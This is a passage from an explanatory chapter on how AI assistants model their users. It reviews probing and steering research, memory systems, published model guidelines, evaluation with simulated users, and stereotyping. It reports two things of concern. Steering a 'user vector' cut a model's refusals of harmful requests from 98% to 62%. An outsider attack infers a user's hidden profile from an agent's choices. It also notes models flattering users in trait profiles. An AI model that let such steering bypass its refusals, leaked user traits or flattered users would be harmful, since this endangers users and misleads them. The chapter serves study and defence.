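3. Check that the request is possible and that the user has permitted it. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only actual consent should change this record, so a user who has accepted the last ten suggestions has not thereby approved the next purchase.
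4. Look for each remaining detail in the request, then in the apps and settings, then in the user's history. Let the request override old habits, and give recent behaviour more weight than a pattern the user has abandoned.
5. Separate facts about the person from facts about the occasion. Past bookings may reveal a favourite restaurant, but they seldom reveal how many people are coming tonight.
6. Estimate the cost of a wrong guess, a question and a missed chance, and use the thresholds to choose one of the four routes below.
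7. Put the necessary questions into one message, list the available options, and mention any important inference so that the user can correct it.
8. Go through the list again if the plan changes or a new option appears.

| Route | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | The evidence makes one value likely enough to act on | The traveller has chosen an aisle seat on every recent flight |
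| Ask | Only the user knows, or the probability lies between the thresholds, and the answer is worth the interruption | The assistant is about to book a hotel without a lift and has no reliable evidence about stairs |
| Default | A question would cost more than the answer is worth, and the default does little harm | Any floor will do in a hotel with a lift |
| Stop | The request is impossible, the user has not given permission, or every default could do harm and the user has not answered | The only room left costs more than the limit the traveller approved |

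## User models in language-model assistants

An assistant built on a language model can hold information about its user in the activations, which the model computes anew as it reads each conversation, in a written profile or memory that the developer stores between conversations, and in the developer's instructions on how to interpret people in general. In the traveller's case, the activations might reflect a passing mention of crutches, the profile might record that every past booking was step-free, and the instructions might require the assistant to check access before booking a hotel without a lift.

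| Place | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Available from the first message, with nothing to store or maintain | Hard to read or correct, and lost when the conversation ends |
| Written profile | Lasts between conversations, and people can read and correct it | Costs money to maintain, goes out of date and may expose private facts |
| Instructions | Cover every user from the first message, and outsiders can check them if the developer publishes them | Contain nothing about the individual |

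### Reading the user from the activations

Researchers usually look for a user model in the activations with a *linear probe*. This is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

```
p(user is an adolescent) = σ(θ · x)
```

Here x is the list of activations at one layer of the network, θ is the probe's weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit θ on conversations where they already know the answer. They keep the probe too simple to compute much by itself, so if it succeeds, the activations must already contain the information in an accessible form.

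Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned attribute. After each conversation they added the beginning of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at its last word. These "reading" probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

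They then tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. They trained a second set of "control" probes at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. Adding a control probe's weights to the activations in ten layers pushes the model towards one value of the attribute. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated a pair of answers to each, for example one pushed towards "male" and the other towards "female". They used GPT-4 to identify which answer was which, and it was right for 93% to 100% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they generated the answers with the reading probes' weights instead, it was right for 80% to 93%.

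Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the assistant at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its user model was pushed towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows these readings beside the chat. Each attribute starts as "unknown", and the display then shows the most likely value and the probe's confidence in it as a percentage. A user who sees a wrong value can set it to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot rewrites its answer to match. The nineteen people who tried the dashboard liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most of the nineteen had a background in science or technology, so other users might react differently.

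The dashboard lets users see and correct part of the assistant's implicit model of them, but it can show only the categories its developers trained probes to detect. Chen and colleagues first included a non-binary gender category, then dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

### How much the wording gives away

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well the text alone predicts the same thing. Garg (2026) made this comparison in *How High Is 0.6?*, using the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. Without using a language model, Garg trained a classifier on how often words, pairs of words and short strings of letters occurred in them.

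| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe falls within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scores below it. Garg calls the classifier's score a *floor* and measures how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

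```
share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)
```

For gender, the floor leaves only eight percentage points of room for improvement, and the probe gains about two of them. A difference of one point would therefore change the share gained a lot, so Garg relies on the direct comparison.

Other probes pass this test. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict where in the world a named place is. The spelling of the name explains 61% of the variation in location, perhaps because many names contain clues to their region. The probe on the largest model explains 91%, which cuts the unexplained variation by about three-quarters. That model evidently encodes information about places that is not in their names.

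The probes for user attributes therefore don't establish that the chat model has a user model, though Garg points out that they don't refute it either. The programs that played the users had instructions to make the attribute show, so any reader could find it in the text. A model could have scored 97% with or without a detailed picture of its user. Some of the clues were also just habits of the program that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% on the three attributes with data from both.

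The objection does not apply to the steering results, because the wording stayed the same in those experiments. The results show that the probes' directions affect what the model writes, but not that the model was using those directions to represent its user before steering. If the direction for low socioeconomic status also represents cheapness in general, steering along it might remove the direct flights without changing how the model represents the traveller.

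A developer who wants to use a probe to predict a user attribute should first train a word-count classifier on the same conversations. If the classifier is as accurate as the probe, it is the better choice, because it takes less compute and doesn't need access to the model's activations. To find out whether the probe adds anything, the developer has to compare the two on conversations in which the user doesn't state the attribute outright.

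### Extracting a user vector

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoid assigned attributes altogether. Their method, from September, looks for what the model would say about its user, whether or not it is true:

1. Take a conversation and ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user. These cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user means harm. Vary the wording and the order of the options, and record the average probability of each answer.
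2. Take the model's activations at the last word of the conversation, and compress them from 4,096 numbers to 128. This shorter list is the *user vector*.
3. Give a second copy of the model one of the questions without the conversation, and add the user vector to its activations.
4. Adjust the compression, and the way of adding the vector back, until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the first. Neither copy of the model changes.

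In symbols, with h for the first copy's activations and h₂ for the second's:

```
user vector        v   = A·h
second copy        h₂′ = h₂ + B·v
train A and B to minimise  KL(first copy's answers ‖ second copy's answers)
```

The second copy does not receive the conversation, so any information specific to this user must come from the vector. Holmov and colleagues trained A and B on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts from a collection designed to get models to misbehave.

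The vector kept nearly all the information that probes could read from the full activations. It was also much better for changing the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the vector from one value of an attribute to another changed the answer about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same kind of push to the full activations and 13% for a random push. But the vector was not very selective, because answers about the other twelve attributes also changed 37% of the time.

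Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy, when tested on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when tested on the models' answers about users in natural conversations. This adds to the doubts about invented users, because a probe that detects explicitly cued attributes almost perfectly may still be a poor guide to what the model infers from ordinary chat.

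Garg's objection still partly applies to the user vector. The vector avoids assigned labels and conversations written to display them, but the wording of a conversation might also predict how a model will answer questions about the user. Holmov and colleagues compare their readings with random vectors and with the full activations, but neither comparison shows how well word counts would do. Passing the vector to a second copy doesn't show this either. The second copy needs only enough information to reproduce the answers, so a summary made from word counts might have worked just as well.

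Their experiment on refusals is harder to explain by wording. Llama-3.1-8B refused a set of harmful requests 98% of the time. When they pushed the vector from "adversarial" towards "benign" without changing the requests, it refused 62% of the time. Random pushes of the same size and a push on gender had much weaker effects, so the direction does influence what the model does.

It is less certain that the direction represents the user. In the training data, the prompts from malicious users were probably also the ones with harmful content, so the push might have made the request seem harmless rather than the user well-meaning. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a friendly style were also almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. An assistant that relied on this reading might treat a sceptical user as a malicious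 one.

Multiple-choice questions also make the model choose between, say, low, middle and high income, even if income played no part in its reply to the user. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may depend on how they ask. They found that the average user vector decodes to a male, European, middle-income user with good intentions, but only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence.

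### A coding agent with a partner that models the user

A written user profile avoids the problem of interpretation, because anyone can read it. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one for programmers. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks and wants. Their system pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. If a programmer asks for a web scraper, the second agent can look up which library they prefer.

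The partner stores what it knows in three layers:

| Layer | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Past sessions | The full record of each session | Every message and action |
| Session models | The user's aim, constraints and preferences in each session | Wants to move a database without losing data, one checked step at a time |
| Overall profile | Patterns across sessions | Likes short answers and questions at the start, always wants type annotations |

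During a session, the coding agent can send the partner a question along with the conversation so far. The partner always has the overall profile and can search the other two layers, by default at most three times. It then returns suggestions and a confidence score. After the session, the partner writes a new session model and updates the profile. The coding agent therefore never has to read the user's history while it works on the code.

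To test this, Zhou and colleagues derived 15 user profiles from 453 real coding sessions and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions. They then took 500 real software problems and had GPT-5, playing the user, turn each detailed description into a casual request. The simulated users knew the full description, but some would answer only one question at a time, and some would answer none once work had begun. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed the problem's original tests.

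With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the agent solved 59.7% of tasks with the partner and 18.1% without it. This comparison overstates the benefit of the user model, because the agent without a partner could not see the past sessions. A fairer baseline is an agent that can search those sessions itself. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding this search lowered the share of tasks solved from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, Zhou and colleagues also had a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent handle both the coding and the user-modelling material, and it solved 27%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from giving the user model to a separate agent.

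The simulated users also rated each session from 1 to 5:

| Model writing the code | No history | Searches past sessions | With the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.26 | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3-480B | 2.48 | 2.54 | 3.24 |

The partner ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in every row, so the agent in the first row was also getting help from a newer model than its own.

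The tests don't check habits such as commit-message style, so the partner probably helped code pass them by helping the agent get missing technical details from users who would answer only if asked in the right way. Having a second model think about the request may also help in itself. On another benchmark, with vague requests but no past sessions, the partner still raised the share of tasks solved from 51.9% to 63.4%.

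With the partner, 21.5% of sessions using Claude Sonnet 4 failed the tests but still got a high rating, compared with 8.8% without the partner. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these sessions and concluded that the simulated users were rewarding careful work and clear communication and had not been misled about the result. A developer who tracked only satisfaction would still miss these failures.

The partner is fairly cheap. An average session cost $1.08 without it, and running it on Claude Sonnet 4 added $0.17, or about 16%. In a test on 100 tasks, a partner running on the much smaller GPT-5 nano added $0.02, and the agent solved 38% of them.

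Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it for their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, the partner made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74% as they were and another 12% with changes. Suggestions worked best when a request left out some details but gave enough technical context, and their success rate dropped sharply when the request was extremely vague. The partner's confidence was typically 90% to 95% for successful suggestions and often closer to 70% for failures.

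This study had no control group, so it can't show whether the developers finished more or better work than they would have without the partner. Some of the suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function, would suit almost any programmer. Acceptance is also weak evidence that advice is right, since volunteers in Microsoft's Excel experiment followed the experts' wrong guesses.

### When more memory does not help

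Plain search failed in that experiment, which suggests that an assistant can have the right history and still not benefit from it. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a friend who likes new experiences, finds parties draining and avoids small talk. If the friend asks what to do on Saturday, a system that searches by topic may find that they once mentioned a rooftop mixer and recommend it, missing the useful evidence in their remarks about other subjects.

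Zhao and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about preferences that the user had never stated. They labelled each preference with one of five personality traits, such as openness or extraversion, at a high or low level. The model then saw preferences on other subjects, which either matched the trait behind the question or did not. They used an existing set of questions and a new set of their own, on which these scores are for the small model Gemma-3-4B:

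| Preferences the model saw | Existing questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 26% |
| Five from mixed traits | 68% | 29% |
| Five from the matching trait | 83% | 63% |
| Matching ones plus some that did not match | 73% | 62% |

Adding preferences that did not match lowered the score on both sets, though only slightly on the new one. In another test, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.5% when the number of mixed preferences increased from 5 to 25. The drop could be chance, but the extra preferences did not help.

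In practice, nobody labels a user's remarks by personality trait. When useful preferences had to be found without labels, an ordinary search tool got 30% of the new questions right, and one trained to look for shared traits got 43%. These results probably overstate how useful traits would be for real people, because the researchers wrote the new questions so that the right answer followed from a trait. Like Rich's stereotypes, a profile based on traits can also be wrong about a particular preference, since an outgoing person can still hate rooftop parties.

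A model that writes such a profile may also flatter the user. When Gemma-3-4B inferred traits from stated preferences, it recognised high levels of a trait every time but low levels at most 40% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to avoid descriptions that sound negative. A model might therefore describe a traveller who likes routine as adventurous.

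Remembering a fact is also different from acting on it without a reminder. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, test whether a model learns a habit from a short experience, keeps it through unrelated conversation and applies it at the first opportunity. They compared three systems with added memory against the models they were built on:

| Memory system | New routines followed, without memory | With memory | Change in overall score |
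|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 51% | 60% | +3.9 |
| MemGPT | 50% | 44% | +2.3 |
| MEM1 | 51% | 27% | −2.1 |

All three systems got better at avoiding what had gone wrong before, but MemAgent and MemGPT still did so only 22% and 25% of the time. The benchmark mostly tests habits with tools and formats, so it is only indirect evidence about user profiles. But one group of tasks does concern the user, requiring the model to notice that technical terms confuse someone and then stop using them. The 17 models Qin and colleagues tested did this only 4% of the time on average. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

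More history can even make an assistant less careful. Once the iPrefBench agent had the full log, it asked about fewer of the details it could learn only by asking. A developer should therefore keep a short summary where the assistant always sees it, and leave the full record for the assistant to search when it has a specific question. A fact such as "cannot climb stairs" belongs in the summary, because an assistant that is not already considering stairs will not search for it.

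### Instructions on how to read people

A new user has no profile, and the developer can't easily check what the activations contain, so published instructions give the clearest account of what the assistant should assume. They describe users in general, like a prior in Bayes' rule.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. They probably also want the program to stay in the same language, though few people would think to say so. Claude should not guess too much about what somebody "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

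OpenAI's *Model Spec* (December 2025) is similar on this point. It tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to address what the user implies without overstepping. It is more specific about the default user. When an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant should generally assume that the user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person. It should also weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the benefit of asking, and lean towards going ahead with the information it has.

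Both documents tell the model not to assume bad intentions without reason. For requests that could do harm, Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others are fine to help with even if most senders do. This approach applies the best single policy from the hotel calculation to intent. It requires an estimate of the mix of senders but no judgement about the individual. Context can shift the estimate. Claude may tell someone more about maximum doses of a medicine if there is good evidence that they are a doctor, though it should remember that people sometimes pretend.

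The documents differ more on vulnerable users. Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgement, asking it to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. OpenAI gives more rules for particular situations, with guidance on self-harm, signs of delusions or mania, and users aged 13 to 17.

Written instructions are easy to inspect and revise, but a model may not follow them. The iPrefBench agents, for example, were instructed to ask but seldom did.

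### Age as a hidden variable

A single hidden fact about the user, such as age, can change an assistant's behaviour. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), OpenAI describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how their use changes over time. If the system estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and the promotion of extreme dieting.

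When the system is not confident about someone's age, or has too little information, ChatGPT defaults to a safer, restricted version. An adult who gets this version by mistake can restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie that an outside company checks.

The thresholds for acting under uncertainty explain this choice. Suppose that restricting an adult by mistake does 1 unit of harm, and giving a child the adult version does 20. The restricted version is then better whenever the chance that the user is under 18 exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If an easy age check halves the harm of restricting an adult, the threshold falls to 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. Asking users their age would be a poor substitute for the check, since a teenager who wants the adult version has a reason to lie.

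Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should instead treat a user as an adult member of the public unless there are signs otherwise, and should not guess someone's age from inconclusive evidence. If there are signs that the user is a minor, it should err on the side of responses suitable for one. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be at least 18, while OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT from the age of 13. An assistant with fewer children among its users needs stronger evidence that a user is a minor before the restricted version becomes the better choice.

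## Testing whether the model helps and whether it harms

A user model is worth keeping only if people do better with it than without it. Five tests can help a developer find out. The later ones are slower and cost more, so it makes sense to run them in this order and stop if the model fails one.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what users did later | The model contains real information about people | Acting on that information helps them |
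| Run the same assistant with and without the model, on the same evidence | The model itself changes the results | The results hold for other kinds of user |
| Try users unlike those it was built on | Where the model breaks down | How common such users are |
| Try real people | People are better off during the trial | The benefit lasts |
| Follow users over time | The model keeps up as people change | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

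### Predicting what users did next

For the first test, the developer builds the model from the early part of each user's record and checks how well it predicts the rest. The record has to be split by date. If the developer held back random events instead, the model could use a purchase in June to "predict" one in May.

In *BehaviorMem*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 1,194 customers of Taobao, a Chinese online shop, with over three years of records. They cut each record into batches of roughly 50 visits or four months, whichever came first. After each batch, the system under test updated its profile of the shopper. A separate language model then used the profile to predict which kinds of product on a list the shopper would buy, save or browse at length in the next batch. A quarter of the items on each list were right, so guessing would score 25%.

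There were two lists. One covered interests the shopper had already shown, and the other covered kinds of product they had never looked at, in parts of the shop they had rarely or never visited. These are the scores with the stronger of two reading models:

| What the reading model saw | Familiar interests | Unfamiliar areas |
|---|---|---|
| Recent raw history | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Categories ranked by use | 65.2% | 44.1% |
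| BehaviorMem profile | 65.0% | 48.3% |
| A-Mem profile | 56.5% | 46.2% |
| Mem0 profile | 44.4% | 42.1% |

BehaviorMem, the researchers' own system, beat the other profiles written by language models. But the raw history did at least as well as BehaviorMem, and a simple ranking of categories matched it on familiar interests. BehaviorMem's main advantage here was its shorter length, about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) compared with 7,300 for the raw history.

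BehaviorMem stores facts about what shoppers did separately from conclusions about their demographics, relationships, interests and situation. When Wang and colleagues hid the conclusions from the weaker reading model, its score on unfamiliar areas fell from 44.3% to 43.2%. The conclusions therefore added only about one point, which is a weak reason to store guesses about a shopper's family.

A high score would not show that a profile helps anyone. The score measures how well the model predicts what people do under present conditions, and helping people changes those conditions. A model could perfectly predict that a traveller never books upper-floor rooms, yet give no indication of whether they would like one in a hotel with a lift. The behaviour it predicts also includes purchases that people regret or that the shop steered them towards.

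Prediction scores also usually weight all errors equally, which is why the more accurate of the two signals in the hotel case was less useful. Training with the most accurate simulated user in Minecraft did not produce the best assistant.

### With and without the model

The second test runs the same assistant on the same tasks with and without the user model. Both versions need the same evidence about the user. Otherwise the test also measures the value of the evidence, as the main ToM-SWE comparison did. Four versions can separate the possible causes of an improvement:

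1. no information about the user
2. the user's raw history
3. the profile built from that history
4. a profile of similar length that belongs to someone else

If the raw history does as well as the profile, the profile is worth building only to save computation or to let people inspect it. If a stranger's profile does as well as the user's own, the improvement doesn't come from knowing this user.

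The developer also needs enough users. Suppose the assistant succeeds for 40% of users without the model and 50% with it. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the *power*) and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. This requires:

```
users per group  =  (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
                 =  7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10²
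                 ≈  384
```

Detecting an improvement from 48% to 50% would take about 9,800 users per group.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. The best agent on iPrefBench completed 48% of 130 tasks. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 130), or about 9 points either way, so its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 39% to 57%.

Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which they differ affect the result. Suppose that in 130 tasks the model turns 20 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures. The gain is 9 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8, so it is probably real. If each version had done a different set of 130 tasks, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

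Four tasks done by one person are less informative than one task done by each of four people. If each user does *m* tasks and results from the same user have a correlation of *r*, the developer has to multiply the number of results needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four tasks per user and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 614 results instead of 384, which takes 154 people.

The developer should count rare harms separately. If none of *n* users is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So if 100 travellers who cannot climb stairs all get suitable rooms in a trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Only one traveller in ten belongs to this group, so the developer should recruit them directly rather than rely on a general sample to include enough of them.

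### Language models in the role of the user

Few developers can recruit hundreds of people for every version of an assistant, so many use a language model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well this works on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks about flights and shopping. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

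The simulators were easier to serve than real customers. GPT-4o wrote a short message in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49%, compared with 15%. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator would often supply the full name, email address and order number at once. Agents scored lower with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than they did with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions.

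Similar average success rates with simulated and real users can hide large differences. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With American users, the average was 45.2%. But at any given level of difficulty, the simulated and real rates differed by 15 points on average. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. Some of that may be chance, since tasks chosen because the agent failed five times in a row will often have a higher success rate when rerun. Chance is a less likely explanation for the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where the agent succeeded with people only 39% of the time.

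The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent scored between 64% and 80% on 375 tasks, depending on which of seven models played the user. In 24% of the agent's successes, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked. These violations hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful task. A developer would learn little about whether an assistant can infer or ask for a hidden fact if the simulated user reveals it in the first message.

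More expensive simulators did not always follow instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.18 per conversation and followed all its instructions 78% of the time, while Gemma-31B cost under $0.02 and did so 85% of the time. Jain and Sandhu measured only whether simulators followed instructions, so even a perfect score would not show that they behave like people.

AppWorld-UL provides some evidence in favour of simulators. GPT-5.5's score stayed between 39% and 45% when different models played the user, and Chen and colleagues judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies wrong. However, they checked the replies one at a time, and each reply can be reasonable by itself even if few real people would stay that patient for a whole conversation.

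### Why simulated users drift

Training chat models to be helpful assistants seems to affect how they play users. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) looked for the cause in a model's activations in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They had a small Qwen model reflect on each of 720 real chats twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations to get a direction that represents the user's role.

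Jeong and colleagues measured this signal in simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages. With all four prompts they tried, it faded as the conversation went on, which suggests that the simulator gradually drifts back towards acting like an assistant. The evidence is indirect, because the signal's correlation with realistic behaviour was only 0.43, or 0.31 after allowing for message length.

They tried to correct the drift by adding the user direction to the activations. The simulator's messages became shorter and more casual, and in a maths-tutoring test its similarity to real students rose from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. All of the gain came from writing style. The simulated students' behaviour did not become more realistic overall, and some of it became exaggerated:

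| Share of messages with | Real students | No correction | Strong correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| A misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| A mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| A clarification question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

The correction also made simulated students more alike, and a tutor that has to distinguish one student from another needs the differences between them. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, strong correction lowered the similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20. Describing the student and giving the length of their real messages worked much better than the correction, raising similarity from 2.57 to 3.50, but a developer can do this only with records of real students.

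Prompting is not a reliable remedy either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Users unlike those the model was built on

A developer can also write simulated users that behave in ways the training data did not include. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is useful, using a version of Overcooked in which onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many artificial partners, produced partners that all made onion soup. When a human partner fetched tomatoes, the agent put onions in the same pot and ruined the soup.

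Yu and colleagues gave their artificial partners hidden preferences by attaching random rewards to events such as picking up a tomato. They removed partners that were nearly identical and trained an agent with the rest. This agent did better than earlier agents when paired with models learned from human play, with partners scripted to have unusual habits, and with real people. Its advantage was larger with the scripted partners than with the learned models. They also found that the learned models did not cover the full range of human play, so an agent can score well with those models and still do badly with people who play differently.

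For a booking assistant, one scripted user might need step-free access but mention it only if asked. Another might use a wheelchair and love adventure holidays, so a trip that fits their habits might not meet their access needs.

Real users also differ in ways a script may miss. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people over 55 the gap was 19 points, though that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers. The simulators' average error was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20 points compared with 12. Testing only with simulators would have missed the gap. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

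### Real people, and changes over time

Simulators are still useful for comparing many versions cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each area, and checking whether the versions rank in the same order.

A trial with people should measure both the outcome and what participants thought of it. In the τ-bench study, participants judged 71% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures to be successes. They judged 33% of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Either measure can be wrong, because the benchmark may reject a valid solution and a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

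Participants in these studies played customers from written instructions, which is a poor test of a user model. Someone told to return a lamp has no history with the shop and no personal reason to return it. To test whether an assistant understands its users, a developer needs people who bring their own tasks, constraints and past records.

The trial also has to last long enough for people to change. A traveller with a broken leg needs step-free rooms for a couple of months, but an assistant whose profile entries never expire would keep booking them for years. A developer can keep copies of each profile from a week, a month and a year ago and compare how well they predict current behaviour. If the older copies do much worse, the model needs more frequent updates or its entries need expiry dates. BehaviorMem can hide a conclusion about a shopper's current situation until new evidence supports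 it.

People may also change because of the assistant. They might learn to word requests in a way it understands, or stop checking its bookings. To detect these changes, the developer should keep a randomly chosen group on the version without the model for the whole trial.

### Answers shaped by stereotypes

An assistant can make assumptions about who a user is from what they talk about. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this with 14,000 scripted conversations and three small open models. The user introduced themselves, with or without giving their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These topics were neutral in some conversations and matched a stereotype of some group in others.

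When users who had not described themselves asked directly what their race or gender was, the models named the group stereotypically associated with the conversation at most 2% of the time. But linear probes detected such assumptions in the models' activations. With Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. The assumptions also appeared in some answers. After one such conversation, Llama 3.1 was asked to write a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", and it described Korean street food and K-pop.

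Even when users stated their gender, the probe read the wrong one from Llama up to 39% of the time if they then discussed topics associated with another gender. Results from these probes are more convincing than results from probes trained on whole conversations, because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained theirs only on the introductions, so the probes could not have learned directly that a particular food or hobby goes with a particular group.

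To fix this, the researchers pushed the activations towards the identity the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the models then ranked the stated group as most likely in over 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Pushing too hard produced answers that consisted only of the group's name. For users who had not stated an identity, the researchers pushed towards "no information". This generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It therefore seems easier to make an assistant follow a user's correction than to stop it from making assumptions.

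A developer should test for stereotypes by changing only the irrelevant details of a request and comparing the answers. Asking the assistant what it believes about the user would have missed most of the problem here.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Hiding a profile does not keep it private if the agent acts on it. For example, if an agent booking a hotel for someone turns down every room that requires stairs, the booking site can guess that the person has trouble climbing them.

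Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, automated this kind of guessing. The attacker is an outsider, such as a service provider, who can send the agent only ordinary requests. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a request that leaves something open, such as a restaurant recommendation with no mention of diet.
2. Note any choice the agent makes that the request did not call for. If it recommends only vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian.
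3. Repeat the request to see whether the choice recurs.
4. Make a different request that would test the same guess, such as arranging catering.
5. Keep only guesses that the agent's choices support and never contradict.

Profiles recovered with up to 16 follow-up requests scored 0.619 for agreement with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier attack scored 0.100. On a balanced subset of the tests, the method scored 0.651 when it chose each request based on earlier answers, but 0.281 when it used a fixed list of about as many requests.

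Li and colleagues also attacked memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With three requests, their attack averaged a score of 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. They used 20 invented users per service and attacked only facts that the service had retained, so the result does not show how much of a real person's history would leak.

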